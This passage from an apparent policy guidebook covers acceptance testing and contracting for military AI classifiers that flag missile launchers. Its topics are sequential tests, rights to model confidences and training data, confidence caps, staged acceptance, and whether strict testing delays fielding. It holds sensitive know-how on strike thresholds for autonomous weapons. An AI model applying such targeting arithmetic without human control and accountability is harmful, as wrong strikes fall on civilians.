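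A sequential test uses fewer reports on average than a fixed test. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War to speed up the inspection of military supplies. With a buyer's risk of 5 percent and a vendor's risk of 10 percent, the system passes after about 93 correct reports with no errors, and each error adds about 30 to the number of correct reports required. The system fails if errors come too quickly, for instance if the third comes within about the first 19 reports. A system that is right 98 percent of the time needs about 200 reports on average, and one that is right 95 percent of the time needs about 120, compared with 311 in the fixed test. The shorter test is useful if each report requires another flight, but testers who already have all the images may as well use them all.

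Every additional condition increases the vendor's risk. A system with a 90 percent chance of passing each of three tests, in clear weather, in cloud and under nets, has a 73 percent chance of passing all three if the results are independent. The buyer's risk does not grow, because a system that is inadequate in any one condition still has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that condition's test. A buyer should therefore list only the conditions in which the force will use the classifier.

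### Rights to confidences, models and data

A vendor could meet every limit in the clause and still prevent anyone from checking. The guidebook cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the Pentagon had issued no AI-specific guidance for buying major weapons with embedded AI. The Department of Defense's operational testing manual has a section on what testers should contribute to contracts, so testers have grounds to ask to contribute before anyone signs.

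At a minimum, the government needs the right to run the frozen model on its own computers and to record all the model's softmax values at full precision. It also needs permission to share the results with other agencies and with contractors who help with testing. Some commercial software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results, and a clause like that could keep one armed service from warning another about an overconfident classifier.

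Fielded systems must log confidences as well. The guidebook notes that diagnostic equipment takes up space, weight and power, and that the government will get it only if the contract requires it. On a small drone, saving the softmax values with a cropped image of each detection would take far less storage than saving the whole video. The log also protects the vendor if a classifier turns out to be overconfident in the field, because it can show whether the sensor and viewing angle were among those the contract covers.

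Access to the training data, including any synthetic images, is harder to negotiate because vendors may regard the data as their most valuable property. Testers want it mainly to confirm that the test vehicles don't also appear in the training images. A vendor that refuses access could let a third party make the comparison and report only the overlaps. If that fails too, the testers can photograph vehicles that did not exist or were not accessible when the vendor collected its images, but this costs more.

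The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of data sharing. The testers can then work out what each level is worth. For example, if seeing the training data would let them reuse 200 archived vehicles instead of replacing them, they can compare the price of access with the price of 200 new sets of photographs.

The government should also buy the right to recalibrate the classifier. It may hold classified images of launchers that it can't give the vendor but could use to correct the confidences. The vendor might reasonably refuse to guarantee a system the government has corrected, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the original confidences available. Testers can then check each version and see which party introduced an error.

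Vendors must not be able to change the model remotely after the test. NSPM-11 supports this restriction by telling agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The word "materially" leaves room for dispute, so the contract should state that any change to a reported confidence is material.

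### When there are too few launchers

Few buyers will ever have 311 independent launcher reports, let alone 311 in each condition. Before weakening the requirement, they can often get more evidence from the launchers they have by testing launchers and other vehicles separately.

At a prevalence of one in 20, at least 95 percent of the reports are correct if at least half of launchers and no more than one in 722 other vehicles receive such a report. Testers can confirm the launcher rate with 20 launchers if at least 15 receive the report, or with five if all of them do. They can confirm the rate for other vehicles by testing about 2,160 of them if none receives the report. If fewer than 95 percent of reports are truly correct, at least one of these conditions is false, and the test of that condition wrongly passes no more than 5 percent of the time. Because the system must pass both tests,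 the buyer's risk of accepting such a system is also at most 5 percent.

Collecting 59 launcher reports from ordinary traffic would take about 118 launchers if the classifier reports half of them. The separate tests replace most of those launchers with trucks and buses, which are easy to photograph, but the tests are still hard to pass. If a classifier reports 80 percent of launchers and one in 10,000 other vehicles, its launcher reports would be right 99.8 percent of the time, but it would pass both tests only 65 percent of the time when tested on 20 launchers. The other vehicles also have to match the mix in the area of operations, especially the fuel trucks and cranes that look most like launchers. Otherwise, the count of 2,160 is misleading.

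If even that is out of reach, the buyer can accept a weaker claim. If testers have 25 independent launcher reports and all are correct, they have shown that at least 88 percent of such reports are right. By the reasoning used earlier to set an engagement threshold, that is enough for decisions in which a wrong strike is up to seven times as bad as a missed launcher, but not for those in which it is 19 times as bad. The buyer can also accept a coarser label. The classifier may produce hundreds of "military vehicle" reports for every "launcher" report, so testers can check the broader label properly. That label is more useful to an analyst searching a large area than to a commander who is allowed to strike launchers but not ambulances.

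Staged acceptance expands the classifier's permitted uses as evidence accumulates. The force might first use the classifier to decide which images an analyst examines, then allow it to recommend targets after the 25 reports, and consider automatic engagement only after the full test. The vendor could receive part of the price at each stage. This works well if more launcher images are likely to arrive. Otherwise, the middle stage tends to become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, so each permission needs an end date. The classifier version must also stay frozen long enough to collect the next batch of reports.

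Limits on use are the most practical choice for a target that testers may never see again before a war. It is safer for the software to cap the reported confidence at the level the test supports than for a written instruction to tell operators not to rely on a number, since an operator in a hurry will still see "launcher, 0.99" on the screen. After 25 correct reports out of 25, the cap would be 0.88. A weapon with a threshold of 0.95 could then never fire on a launcher report alone. The software can still use the uncapped values to sort the analyst's queue. A cap makes a good classifier underconfident, but the buyer can raise the cap as evidence accumulates.

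### Does a strict requirement delay useful systems?

Pentagon leaders think testing already takes too long. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". The January strategy counts testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

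For a good classifier, the objection has considerable force. Suppose a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, and a weapon acts on 100 launcher reports:

| Share of reports that are right | Launchers hit | Wrong strikes, counted as missed launchers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | 38 | 60 |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 60% | 60 | 760 | −700 |

Keeping the first system out of service loses the equivalent of 60 launchers for every 100 reports. A test that rejects such a system 70 percent of the time is a bad one, and a buyer who insists on 59 out of 59 because it sounds rigorous supports the critics' argument.

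However, the table shows why fielding first and testing later is a poor answer. The third system does more than ten times as much harm as the first does good, but both may report the same 0.98 before the test, and the buyer can't tell which one it has without labelled launcher reports. Fielding early helps only if the system is at least as good as the one in the second row.

Much of the delay is avoidable. Testers can start photographing vehicles when the program begins, long before the vendor has a finished network. Programs can use CDAO's ready-made software for testing models instead of writing their own. The requirement also covers only one label, and only when the classifier's confidence is above a set level. Analysts can use the classifier to search images while testing continues.

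Some delay will remain, and in an emergency a commander may reasonably want an untested system. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. A waiver may get the weapon to the front sooner, but it provides no evidence that the weapon's confidence is calibrated. The cap should therefore stay in place until testers have checked enough reports to raise it.
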